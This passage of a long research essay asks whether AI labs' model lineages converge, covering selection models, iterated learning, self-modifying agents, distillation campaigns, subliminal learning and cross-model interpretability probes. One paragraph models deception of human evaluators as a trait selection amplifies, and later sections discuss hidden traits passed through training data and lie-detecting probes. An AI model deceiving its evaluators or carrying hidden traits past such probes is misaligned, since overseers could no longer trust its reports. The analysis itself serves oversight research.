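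- y(t) is a list of the abundances of all programs in generation t, or roughly how much of each is running.

In each generation, we multiply every program's abundance by its fitness, then divide the result among its successors according to Q. If F is a table with the fitness values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then after t generations

y(t) = (QF)ᵗ y(0)

Suppose the root has an abundance of 1 and a fitness of 1, and is equally likely to design A or B. A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

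| Generation | Abundance of A's line | Abundance of B's line | B's share | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 40% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 73% | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 128 | 99% | 1.99 |

A's line is ahead at first, but B's line takes over because its later members are better. Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent. If Zₙ(s) is the total abundance of program n's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of n, then the exponent is

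gₙ = the limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows

For A, Z is always 3, so the exponent is 1, the limit of 3^(1/s). For B, Z is 2^(s−1), so the exponent is 2. A descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's, and any branch with a lower exponent than the root's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

Average fitness fell from 2 to 1.25 in the second generation, even though people gave the fitter program more computing power. A standard result in biology, the Price equation, explains why:

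change in average fitness = (variance of fitness) / (average fitness) + average change from parent to offspring

where the last average gives more weight to fitter parents. The first term is the effect of selection and can't be negative. Here it is 1/2 = 0.5. The second term is the effect of redesign, which is −1.25 here because A's successors are much worse than A. Random mutations usually make this term negative. A competent designer should make it positive, but nothing in Harris's model guarantees that. If every program has exactly one successor and each is worse than the last, fitness can even fall towards zero.

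Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value, f*, if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original program and produces only copies of itself.

For any threshold a just below f*, locked programs with a fitness above a multiply by more than a in every generation. All other programs together multiply by at most a, because each of them either has a fitness of a or less, or loses at least a share η of its offspring to the fitter locked group. The locked group therefore grows faster and takes over. Because a can be arbitrarily close to f*, average fitness must approach f*.

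The conditions are demanding. If programs merely have a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as themselves, average fitness can fluctuate forever, though its long-run geometric average is at least η × f*. If fitness has no upper limit, a large share of the population can be useless at any time, even with locking.

### Equal fitness with different designs

Average fitness can reach its maximum without the designs becoming alike. Suppose the root is equally likely to design a Transformer or a network that keeps a running summary. Both have a fitness of 2, the highest reachable value, and both then only copy themselves. Each design's abundance doubles every generation, so each remains half of the population forever.

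This depends on their fitness being exactly equal. Harris gives an example of two branches, one with a constant fitness of 1 and the other with a fitness of t/(t + 1) in generation t. The second branch becomes almost as fit as the first, and both have a lineage exponent of 1, but the second branch's abundance falls as 1/t. By generation 99 it is only 1% less fit than the first branch but makes up about 1% of the population.

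A slightly worse branch dies out here because both branches draw on one pool of computing power. Rival companies have separate budgets, so a slightly worse design could survive at one of them for as long as the company can pay for it. Giving each company its own tree would then be more accurate. Even if both trees met the locking conditions, the fitness of each company's programs would approach the highest value reachable from its own starting program, and these values could differ.

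The tree also rules out two branches converging on the same program, because of the assumption that each program can arise in only one way. But branches can share a trait, Harris's term for any property that a program either has or lacks, such as being a Transformer.

Deception could be such a trait. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them. If programs pass on the two parts independently and the locking conditions hold, both parts approach their highest reachable values. Two companies that allocate computing power based on human impressions could therefore both end up with deceptive models, though the mechanisms for deception might differ. Harris suggests using objective tests instead, which could still reward cheating but wouldn't specifically reward deceiving people.

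The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any merging of their code. If one laboratory's system could learn from another's, designs could spread between lineages, and the lineages might converge much more than the model allows.

### A chain of learners and its biases

Harris's model takes the design probabilities Q as given. They presumably depend on a system's biases, meaning the designs it prefers when the evidence allows several. Research on how languages change suggests how to work out the effect of such biases over many generations.

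In iterated learning, each learner learns from what the previous one produced, as children learn a language from adults who once learned it themselves. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain of learners who reason by Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before seeing any data. It updates these probabilities using the data it receives, which gives the posterior. It then picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

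Suppose each AI system in a series writes code in one of two styles, modular (many small parts) or single-block. Each system sees one sample of its predecessor's code and infers the style from it. The prior probability of the modular style is 0.7. A modular system produces a sample that looks modular with probability 0.8, and a single-block system does so with probability 0.2.

If the sample looks modular, the posterior probability of the modular style is

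(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

and if it looks like a single block, the probability is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

We can now work out how likely each style is to lead to a modular successor:

- after a modular system: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.37 ≈ 0.80
- after a single-block system: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37 ≈ 0.48

The table shows the probability that a system is modular, depending on how the chain began.

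| Generations after the start | Modular start | Single-block start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Both chains approach 0.7, which is the prior. Griffiths and Kalish prove that this happens for any set of hypotheses, as long as the chain can get from each of them to every other. Once the probability of each hypothesis h equals its prior P(h), the data d that the next learner sees have their expected overall probabilities P(d), and the chance that this learner picks h is

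Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. The probabilities therefore stay where they are. Before that point, each learner brings the chain closer to the prior, because the original data enter only once while the prior enters in every generation.

In *Iterated Learning* (2007), an experiment in which people learned mathematical functions from one another confirmed that such chains settle on the learners' biases.

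### Do equal biases bring lineages together?

This result suggests that lineages with the same biases will meet and lineages with different biases will part. That is true of the probabilities, but not necessarily of any two actual lineages. If two laboratories' chains both have a prior of 0.7 and run separately, the chance that their systems eventually have the same style is

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

Two chains then have a 58% chance of agreeing, whether they started with the same style or different ones. Chains that started with different styles have therefore converged, since their chance was 0% at the start, while chains that started with the same style have diverged from 100%. Two chains with the same bias reliably produce the same design only if that bias is strong. If both had a prior of 0.99, their chance of agreement would be about 98%. If one had a prior of 0.99 and the other 0.01, it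 would be about 2%.

The outcome also depends on how learners choose. If they always pick the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random, a system in the example above adopts whatever style the sample suggests, because 0.37 is below one half. Each style then passes to the next generation with probability 0.8, and in the long run both are equally common. The prior makes no difference if it is between 0.5 and 0.8. If it is above 0.8, every system after the first is modular, whatever the sample looks like. A small difference between two laboratories' biases could therefore have no effect or a very large one.

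Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can resemble picking the most probable hypothesis. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to tell whether a language model's decisions are random or deterministic in this sense. Researchers have used iterated learning to estimate language models' priors, but *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

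Two other assumptions matter even more for AI lineages:

- Every learner has the same prior. A self-improving system may change its successor's biases, in which case the chain has no fixed point to settle on.
- Each learner sees only what its predecessor produced. AI companies also use human text and test their models on real tasks, and strong evidence from outside can outweigh the prior. If two companies see the same evidence, it could bring their lineages together even if their biases differ.

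Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran a chain of this kind with language models. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained the next model on them. They always started from the same base model, so the bias stayed the same while the data changed. They then measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures.

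When the chain started from ordinary text, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When it started from artificial, perfectly regular text, the score began at 0.52, rose to 0.54 and fell to 0.33. The two chains ended with similar scores despite their different starts, as we would expect if the model's bias determines the outcome.

In another version of the experiment, a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could extract information from it, whether it was consistent and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Training only on the highest-scoring 70% of passages kept the score from collapsing, but training on a random 70% did not. Two laboratories with identical base models could therefore still diverge if they selected their training data differently. However, the experiment measured text, so it provides little evidence about the networks'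 internals.

### Models that rewrite their own prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from four companies change their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Every run began with an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, then adopted it, rejected it or declared itself finished. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

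In each run, Stroganov gave the model one of three instructions: do whatever it liked, make itself happier, or make itself better. Each model had three runs with each instruction, for 54 runs in total. The table shows how many of each set of three runs ended because the model declared itself finished.

| Model | No assigned goal | Become happier | Become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
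| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Stroganov calls this "convergence", but it means only that a run stopped, not that different models became more alike. Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction. Both Claude models always stopped, while GPT-4o stopped only once, and another of its runs was still going when Stroganov extended it to 101 rounds. The instruction clearly mattered for Grok-4 and GPT-5.1, however. Three runs per combination are too few to estimate precise rates.

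The prompts all began empty, so they could only become less alike. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to make itself happier, it ended one run with an eight-word prompt: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-5.1, given the same instruction, ended a run with a 2,813-word prompt, much of it giving itself permission to feel glad or to stop worrying. Gemini-3 Pro kept inventing new characters for itself, such as the Weaver and the Gardener, each of which criticised the one before.

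The design is similar to Travisano's experiment on maltose, with six models as founders and repeated runs of each. Stroganov checked the final prompts for words related to values such as honesty and safety, then divided the number of values two prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. This ratio averaged 0.59 for pairs of runs from the same model and 0.48 for pairs from different models. The starting model therefore had a lasting but modest effect on the prompts.

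Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in most runs of every model. This is weak evidence that self-modification causes convergence, because all three already appeared in the first prompt each model wrote and probably came from training. When Stroganov asked five of the original models directly about their values, each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's answers. That fits the idea that a chain settles on its learner's biases.

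The changes also had surprisingly little effect on what some models did. When GPT-4o tried to improve itself, about 30% of the distinct words in its prompt were new in each round. Stroganov took 20 of these changes, generated answers with the prompts from before and after each one, and had GPT-4o judge blind which answer was better. GPT-4o picked the other answer every time their order was swapped, so it couldn't reliably tell them apart. For GPT-5.1, the judge preferred the older prompt's answer in eight comparisons and the newer one's in three.

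Only the prompts changed in these runs, so the experiment can't show whether self-improvement makes representations or mechanisms more alike.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Other systems rewrite the software around a fixed network. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which produces modified versions of itself. The system tests these versions on coding problems and stores successful ones in an archive, from which it chooses the parents of later versions. However, a fixed procedure written by people determines what each agent should try to improve.

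*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a program with one part that performs tasks and another that modifies the whole program. Because the second part can also modify itself, the program can improve how it makes improvements.

Unlike Harris's tree, the archive also lets the system return to earlier agents. The system is more likely to choose an agent as a parent the better it performs and the fewer working offspring it has, so an older, weaker agent with few offspring can still become a parent. When Zhang and colleagues removed this branching search, the agents made little or no progress. Trying several paths and going back to old ones may make a lineage less dependent on its early accidents, although everything in the archive still descends from one starting agent.

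Some of the improvements were useful well beyond the tasks that produced them. Hyperagents that had developed while reviewing papers and designing robot rewards were also good at producing agents that grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Almost all this advantage came from the part that makes modifications, which had acquired features such as a lasting memory and a way to track performance. If such features help with almost any task, separate lineages might well develop them independently.

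*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Huawei, is evidence of the opposite tendency. It gives an agent a scientific or programming problem, a fixed scoring rule and a limited number of attempts. After each batch of attempts, the agent can change how it searches, what it remembers, which tools it uses and how it divides work among its assistants. For example, if it keeps developing one family of solutions with smaller and smaller gains, it can write a tool that tracks each family's progress and then direct more effort to the neglected ones.

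Ahmed and colleagues tested *Organon* on 21 problems and found that it developed different search strategies for different problems. It also corrected or reversed some of its earlier changes, which Harris's one-way tree doesn't allow. Two copies of such an agent could therefore diverge just by working on different problems. Two AI companies with different customers might see the same effect in the tools their models build for themselves.

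Hyperagents and *Organon* both improve substantially, but good performance doesn't show whether separate runs wrote similar code. Even if they did, the similarity could come from the underlying network, which stays fixed and proposes all the changes. A better test would start several runs from each of several companies' models, all on the same task, and compare the resulting programs. If programs from different models became as similar as those from repeated runs of one model, that would be good evidence of convergence in their software. To learn about internals, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with systems that also train their successors.

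## How independent the labs' lineages are

Two lineages are independent if neither influences the other and nothing influences both except the facts about what works. If Claude and GPT both gave their successors the same new design, the two lineages might have found it separately, one might have taken it from the other, or both might have taken it from the same paper. Shared ancestry rules out independence from the start, but lineages with different ancestors can also lose it later.

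The source of a similarity affects how long it will last. Imagine that two laboratories each make many small design choices, and that every choice has two options. Suppose the options are equally good. Each laboratory follows a published recipe for a random 80% of its choices and tosses a coin for the others. The two agree whenever both follow the recipe and half the time otherwise, so the share of choices on which they agree is

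0.8² + (1 − 0.8²)/2 = 0.82

Now suppose that there is no recipe but one option is always better, and each laboratory's experiments identify it 90% of the time. The share is then

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Comparing the designs would show 82% agreement in both cases. But if new recipes stopped appearing, agreement on later choices would fall to 50% in the first case and stay at 82% in the second.

Copying also reduces how much we can learn from several similar lineages. Lenski's twelve populations lived in separate flasks, so each was a separate trial. If n trials all have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as informative as the average of

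n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent trials. Five laboratories with a correlation of 0.5 would count as about 1.7 independent ones.

### AI designers with similar ideas

As AI systems propose more of the changes to their successors, those systems' habits could make lineages similar even if the companies exchanged nothing. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took the code and data from five recent machine-learning papers, removed each paper's own method, and asked AI agents to beat the older methods that remained. The main agent used GPT-5.

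In one task, the agents had to teach a classifier new classes without making it forget the old ones. In more than 20 runs, every method trained a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) and penalised changes to whatever had mattered for the old classes. The agents gave their methods names such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, which made them look more different than they were. On each of the other four tasks, most or all of the methods were also variations on one idea.

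Garikaparthi and colleagues think the agents often settled early on an approach suggested by the older methods in the code. The agents shared that code, so agents that started from different code, as rival companies' agents do, might not have agreed. The agreement also doesn't show that the idea was good. The best of three GPT-5 runs reached 80.4% accuracy on the classifier task, while an older method that the agent already had reached 86.8%. But poor execution may explain much of this gap, because an agent given a hint describing the human researchers' winning idea still reached only 78.5%.

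*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compares research ideas from five language models with human papers. The models generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five agent set-ups and starting each idea from five published papers. Tang and Yang turned every idea and paper into a list of numbers and measured breadth, the average distance between pairs from the same area. Breadth was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for the human papers. Ideas from two different models were only slightly further apart than the AI ideas overall, at 0.570. AI ideas were more concentrated than human papers in 11 of 12 fields, all except mathematics.

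The difference from human papers is modest. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest set of ideas (0.518), so a stronger model doesn't necessarily produce more varied ideas. The AI ideas also stayed closer to their five starting papers (average distance 0.322) than later human papers citing those five did (0.410). Designers that stay close to their starting point will make similar proposals if they start from the same place, but may keep lineages apart if they start from different places.

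Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, compared different companies' models more directly. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and OpenAI the same papers in materials science and biology and asked for hypotheses extending each paper. In materials science, the average similarity was 0.64 between hypotheses from different companies' models and 0.72 between repeated answers from one model. In biology, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76.

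They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. It is 1 if all the items are identical and n if the n items have nothing in common. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored only 3.6.

The two results are largely the same finding in different units. The Vendi score comes from a table K of the similarities between every pair of items. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

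exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Ten hypotheses that all had a similarity of 0.72 to one another would score about 3.1, and ten with a similarity of 0.64 would score about 3.8. Some of this similarity is there because all the hypotheses were about the same paper. Without hypotheses from human scientists for comparison, we can't tell how much comes from the models' tendency to generate similar ideas.

### A case where agents were as varied as people

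Coding agents from two companies showed more variety in a social-science study. In an earlier project, 73 human research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and analysed it in many different ways. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex tried 18, compared with 16 per team in a sample of the human teams. None of the agents' models exactly matched any human one, but the agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams.

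This seems to contradict the *ResearchGym* result, but the two studies counted different things. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked for the central idea behind each method. Alizadeh and colleagues recorded small decisions, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration. They also counted how many models each run tried, but runs that each try many models can still be similar to one another. AI designers could therefore agree on the main features of a successor and still differ on the details.

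The two companies' agents also tended to choose different statistical methods. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each method in 70% of its runs. If such preferences extend to designing AI systems, successors designed by Claude and GPT could differ consistently. The agents also changed their methods when the prompt gave them an anti-immigration view, although their average estimates stayed about the same. A laboratory could use its instructions to push the AIs that design its successors towards unusual choices.

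### Common data, methods, staff and chips

Some of the similarity between AI designers probably comes from their training data. The leading companies train their models on much the same public web pages and code, and the models learn about AI research from the same papers. The web also contains more and more text written by language models, so one company's model can learn from another's without anyone intending it.

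Bisht and colleagues point to two further causes. Companies train their models to give answers people prefer, which pushes the answers towards what those people already agree on. Repeated training on AI-written text also makes successive models lose rare content. Two lineages that lost their rare content this way would mainly keep the common content they share.

Published methods spread faster than web text. In January 2025, DeepSeek published its method for training the reasoning model R1, and researchers elsewhere reproduced parts of it within weeks. Employees who change companies also bring unpublished knowledge. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI.

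Hardware also narrows the choice of designs. AI chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits Transformers because they can process all the words of a training text at once. A design that must handle one word at a time leaves much of the chip idle. If one laboratory moved to chips with different strengths, it might be able to train designs that are too expensive for its rivals.

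### Distillation between companies

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, links lineages more directly. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but several have accused competitors of distilling their models without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step, and to grade answers to provide rewards for training another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A lab that does this can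 train its lineage on outputs from each new generation of another lineage.

By September, Anthropic had identified five campaigns to distill Claude, involving nearly 200 million exchanges in total, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of these exchanges to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

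Three US agencies made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of these companies' AI development. According to the advisory, Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations.

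All these accounts come from the companies that lost data or from their government, and some details are inconsistent. For example, the advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies describe the same practice, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors on their platforms.

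If the accounts are broadly right, several lineages share teacher models. The agencies report that MiniMax used data from Claude and Gemini, and that StepFun used data from Claude and GPT. MiniMax's and StepFun's models could resemble each other because both learned from Claude. Bisht and colleagues treated Moonshot as one of four independent providers, but distillation may also explain some of the similarity they found between companies.

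Distillation makes models' behaviour more alike, but not necessarily their internals. Nielsen and colleagues' bird classifiers copied their teachers' probabilities but still lost information such as crest colour. A company that distils a rival's model usually has even less to copy, because it sees the model's text but not its probabilities. Copying written reasoning might make the two models' intermediate steps more alike, but only if both models rely on the steps they write down.

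### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's.

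Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why a common base matters. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and θ + d the teacher's weights after a small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. A student that starts at θ and takes one small step to copy the teacher changes its weights by

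s = ηJᵀJd

where η is the step size. The dot product of the student's change with the teacher's change is then

s·d = η‖Jd‖²

This can't be negative, so the student's step never moves it against the teacher's change, and usually moves it some way in the same direction. This holds for inputs on any subject, including number sequences. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so its step may be unrelated to d.

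Subliminal learning should therefore matter more within a lineage than between rival companies. A company that builds a new model on an old base could pass on a hidden trait this way, while one that starts again from random weights probably wouldn't. Companies that fine-tune the same open-weight model also share a base, so a trait could pass between their models.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. If this is right, companies that train all of a model's weights have less reason to worry about the effect. Researchers have found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as well as in small open models, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how its fine-tuning service trains models.

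### What lineages gain by sharing

Lineages can improve more by learning from each other. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its branches separate, so an agent learns only from its own history. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let agents from different branches share their code changes, attempted solutions, logs and results. After producing about the same number of agents, their system solved 71.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, compared with 56.7% for separate branches. On a test in several programming languages, it solved 88.3%, compared with 68.3%.

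In *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), each change to an agent leaves a short record of what was tried and how much it helped or hurt, so that agents in other lineages can see successes to copy and failures to avoid. *MetaShare* matched or exceeded the final scores of Hyperagents and found its best agent in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer rounds. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers took many of the Hyperagents results from the original paper instead of running that system again.

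Sharing doesn't have to make agents the same. *MetaShare* regularly tells agents to try kinds of change that the lineages have neglected. Weng and colleagues choose parents by the score

performance × √novelty

where novelty is high if an agent solves different problems from the agents most like it. An agent with a performance of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.24, while a weaker but more unusual one with 0.50 and 0.36 scores 0.30, so the system prefers the unusual one.

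In both experiments, one team controlled all the lineages and could make them share. Rival companies keep their experiments secret, but the results suggest that a competitor's records, including those of its failures, would be very valuable. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to obtain this knowledge through publications, hiring or distillation.

### Which architectures have spread

Companies that release their models' weights also reveal their architectures. The table compares five such models from late 2024 and 2025. All are at least partly Transformers, and all are mixture-of-experts models, which contain parallel sub-networks called experts.

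| Model | Experts used per token | How its layers use earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 of 257 | Attention to a compressed record of all earlier tokens |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 9 of 385 | The same method as DeepSeek-V3 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 8 of 128 | Attention to all earlier tokens, with some stored data shared to save memory |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 4 of 128 | Half the layers attend to all earlier tokens, half to the nearest 128 |
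| Qwen3-Next-80B (Alibaba) | 11 of 513 | Three in four layers keep a running summary, and the fourth uses attention |

The companies had all adopted mixture-of-experts designs but handled earlier text in different ways. At least one of the similarities is due to copying, because Moonshot openly based Kimi K2's architecture on DeepSeek-V3's. Qwen3-Next moved furthest from the ordinary Transformer by mixing attention with layers similar to Mamba's. Alibaba's two models in the table, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next, differ more in how they handle earlier text than Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 do, so a single lineage can vary as much as two separate ones.

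MiniMax moved away from full attention and then returned to it. In its M1 model, released in June 2025, only one layer in eight used full attention, and the others used a method that needs less computation. Its M2 model, released that October, used full attention throughout. MiniMax said it switched back because the other method had done worse on complex reasoning at large scale and had less mature software. Other laboratories could discover the first problem for themselves. The second depends on what the rest of the industry uses, and would matter less if more companies built software for the alternative.

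AI systems have also begun to search for architectures themselves. In 2025, researchers in China introduced ASI-Arch, a group of language-model agents that proposed, coded and tested alternatives to ordinary attention. It ran 1,773 experiments and produced 106 designs that the researchers considered state of the art. These designs relied on a narrower set of familiar parts, such as gates and convolutions, than the rest. The search seems to have converged, but it was a single search that began from one existing design, so it can't show whether another company's model would have settled on the same parts.

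### What secrecy and private research could change

Rival labs could become more independent if they shared less of what they know. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep the architectures of their strongest models secret. If AI systems come to make most of the important discoveries inside these companies, fewer of those discoveries will appear in the papers everyone now learns from.

Private research could also make AI designers' ideas less similar. Bisht and colleagues note that published papers leave out most failures, and describe a case in which a model trained on unpublished failed chemistry experiments chose better experiments than experienced chemists did. An AI laboratory has records of thousands of failed training runs. Models trained on these records would learn which ideas had failed in their own laboratory's systems, so rival laboratories' models would learn different things.

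Companies are trying to stop distillation as well. Anthropic is developing safeguards that make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate their defences through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Fudan University (2026). The US agencies go further and recommend that companies subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. A student trained on altered answers might end up less like its teacher than a model that never copied it.

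Secrecy would have much less effect on similarities that arise because one design is better. Each laboratory could find that design through its own experiments, though it might take longer without help from the others.

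## Reusing interpretability tools on another lab's models

Suppose Anthropic has trained a probe that detects lying in Claude, and a government institute wants to check GPT for lying too. The institute can't run the same probe on GPT, because the probe's weights correspond to directions in Claude's activations. But it could try to adapt the probe, reuse the labels researchers have given Claude's features, or build a new probe by the same method.

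Adapting the finished probe requires the most similarity. GPT would have to encode lying in much the same way as Claude, and the institute would need a map between the two models' activations. Reusing a label requires less similarity. The activations can differ, as long as each model has a feature that responds to the same thing and someone has matched the two features. Reusing the method requires the least, because anyone who can read GPT's activations can train a new linear probe on them. That probe will work if GPT encodes lying along some direction, even if it differs from Claude's.

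Researchers already apply one company's methods to another's models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that shows the concepts a model is ready to put into words at each point in its processing. Three months later, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) presented an improved version with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model. The lens consists of one linear map per layer, calculated from the model's responses to small changes, so using it on Qwen meant calculating new maps with the same procedure.

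### Carrying a probe from one model to another

Let h_A and h_B be the activations of models A and B for the same text. The simplest useful map between them multiplies by a matrix P and adds a constant c:

h_A ≈ Ph_B + c

To find P and c, researchers run many texts, which don't need labels, through both models and minimise the squared error. As in the theorem about models with equal outputs, a probe with weights w for model A becomes a linear probe for model B, with weights Pᵀw and an adjusted constant. The same map can convert any number of probes, so it saves more work when researchers want to detect more properties.

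In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested such maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They trained a map in each direction, with a penalty if mapping activations to the other model and back did not return the originals. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on activations mapped from the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model.

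Whole feature dictionaries transferred less well. An SAE moved from a small model to a large one was better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the large model. This is partly because the smaller Pythia's activations have 512 dimensions and the larger one's have 768, so the transferred SAE can't detect anything in at least 256 of the larger model's dimensions. Still, training that started from the transferred SAE took 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch to explain about 90% of the variance.

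Chen and colleagues also transferred steering directions, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The directions were meant to make a Gemma model answer in another language. Some worked about as well as directions computed on the receiving model, while others hardly worked at all, so the average success rate would be a poor guide to whether a particular direction would transfer.

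The two models in each pair had learned from the same data, so results between rival companies' models could be worse. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tests a harder case, models trained separately on different languages. At the best layers, a rotation alone matched an English model's representations to their counterparts in a French model with 98% accuracy and in a Russian model with 99%. The remaining error was spread over many directions in which the activations vary relatively little, and more flexible maps did not improve the matching.

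A map from one model's activations to another's could miss minor directions that matter for safety. If the difference between lying and telling the truth accounts for only 1% of the variance in a model's activations, a map could lose that information completely and still reproduce the other 99%. Something similar may have happened in an experiment reported in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), in which researchers trained probes to predict which steps in a model's written reasoning were important. The models largely agreed on which steps these were, but a probe trained on one model was less accurate on another's mapped activations. The map reproduced the activations closely overall, but it may have missed the directions the probe used. The models could also encode importance differently.

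A good overall fit therefore doesn't show that a transferred probe works. Researchers would still have to test it on known lies and honest answers from the new model, so transferring the probe saves less effort than they had hoped. They also need to decide which layer to read. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), which tested probes on 42 pairs of models, compared two ways of doing this. One used the receiving model's best probe as it was. The other, which also requires labelled examples, picked whichever of that model's probes worked best on the mapped activations.

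### When a mapped state has no effect

Even a map that preserves information might not let researchers control the receiving model. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested information preservation and control with four models from different developers. Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral process text from left to right, while the part of FLAN-T5 used in the study processes it in both directions.

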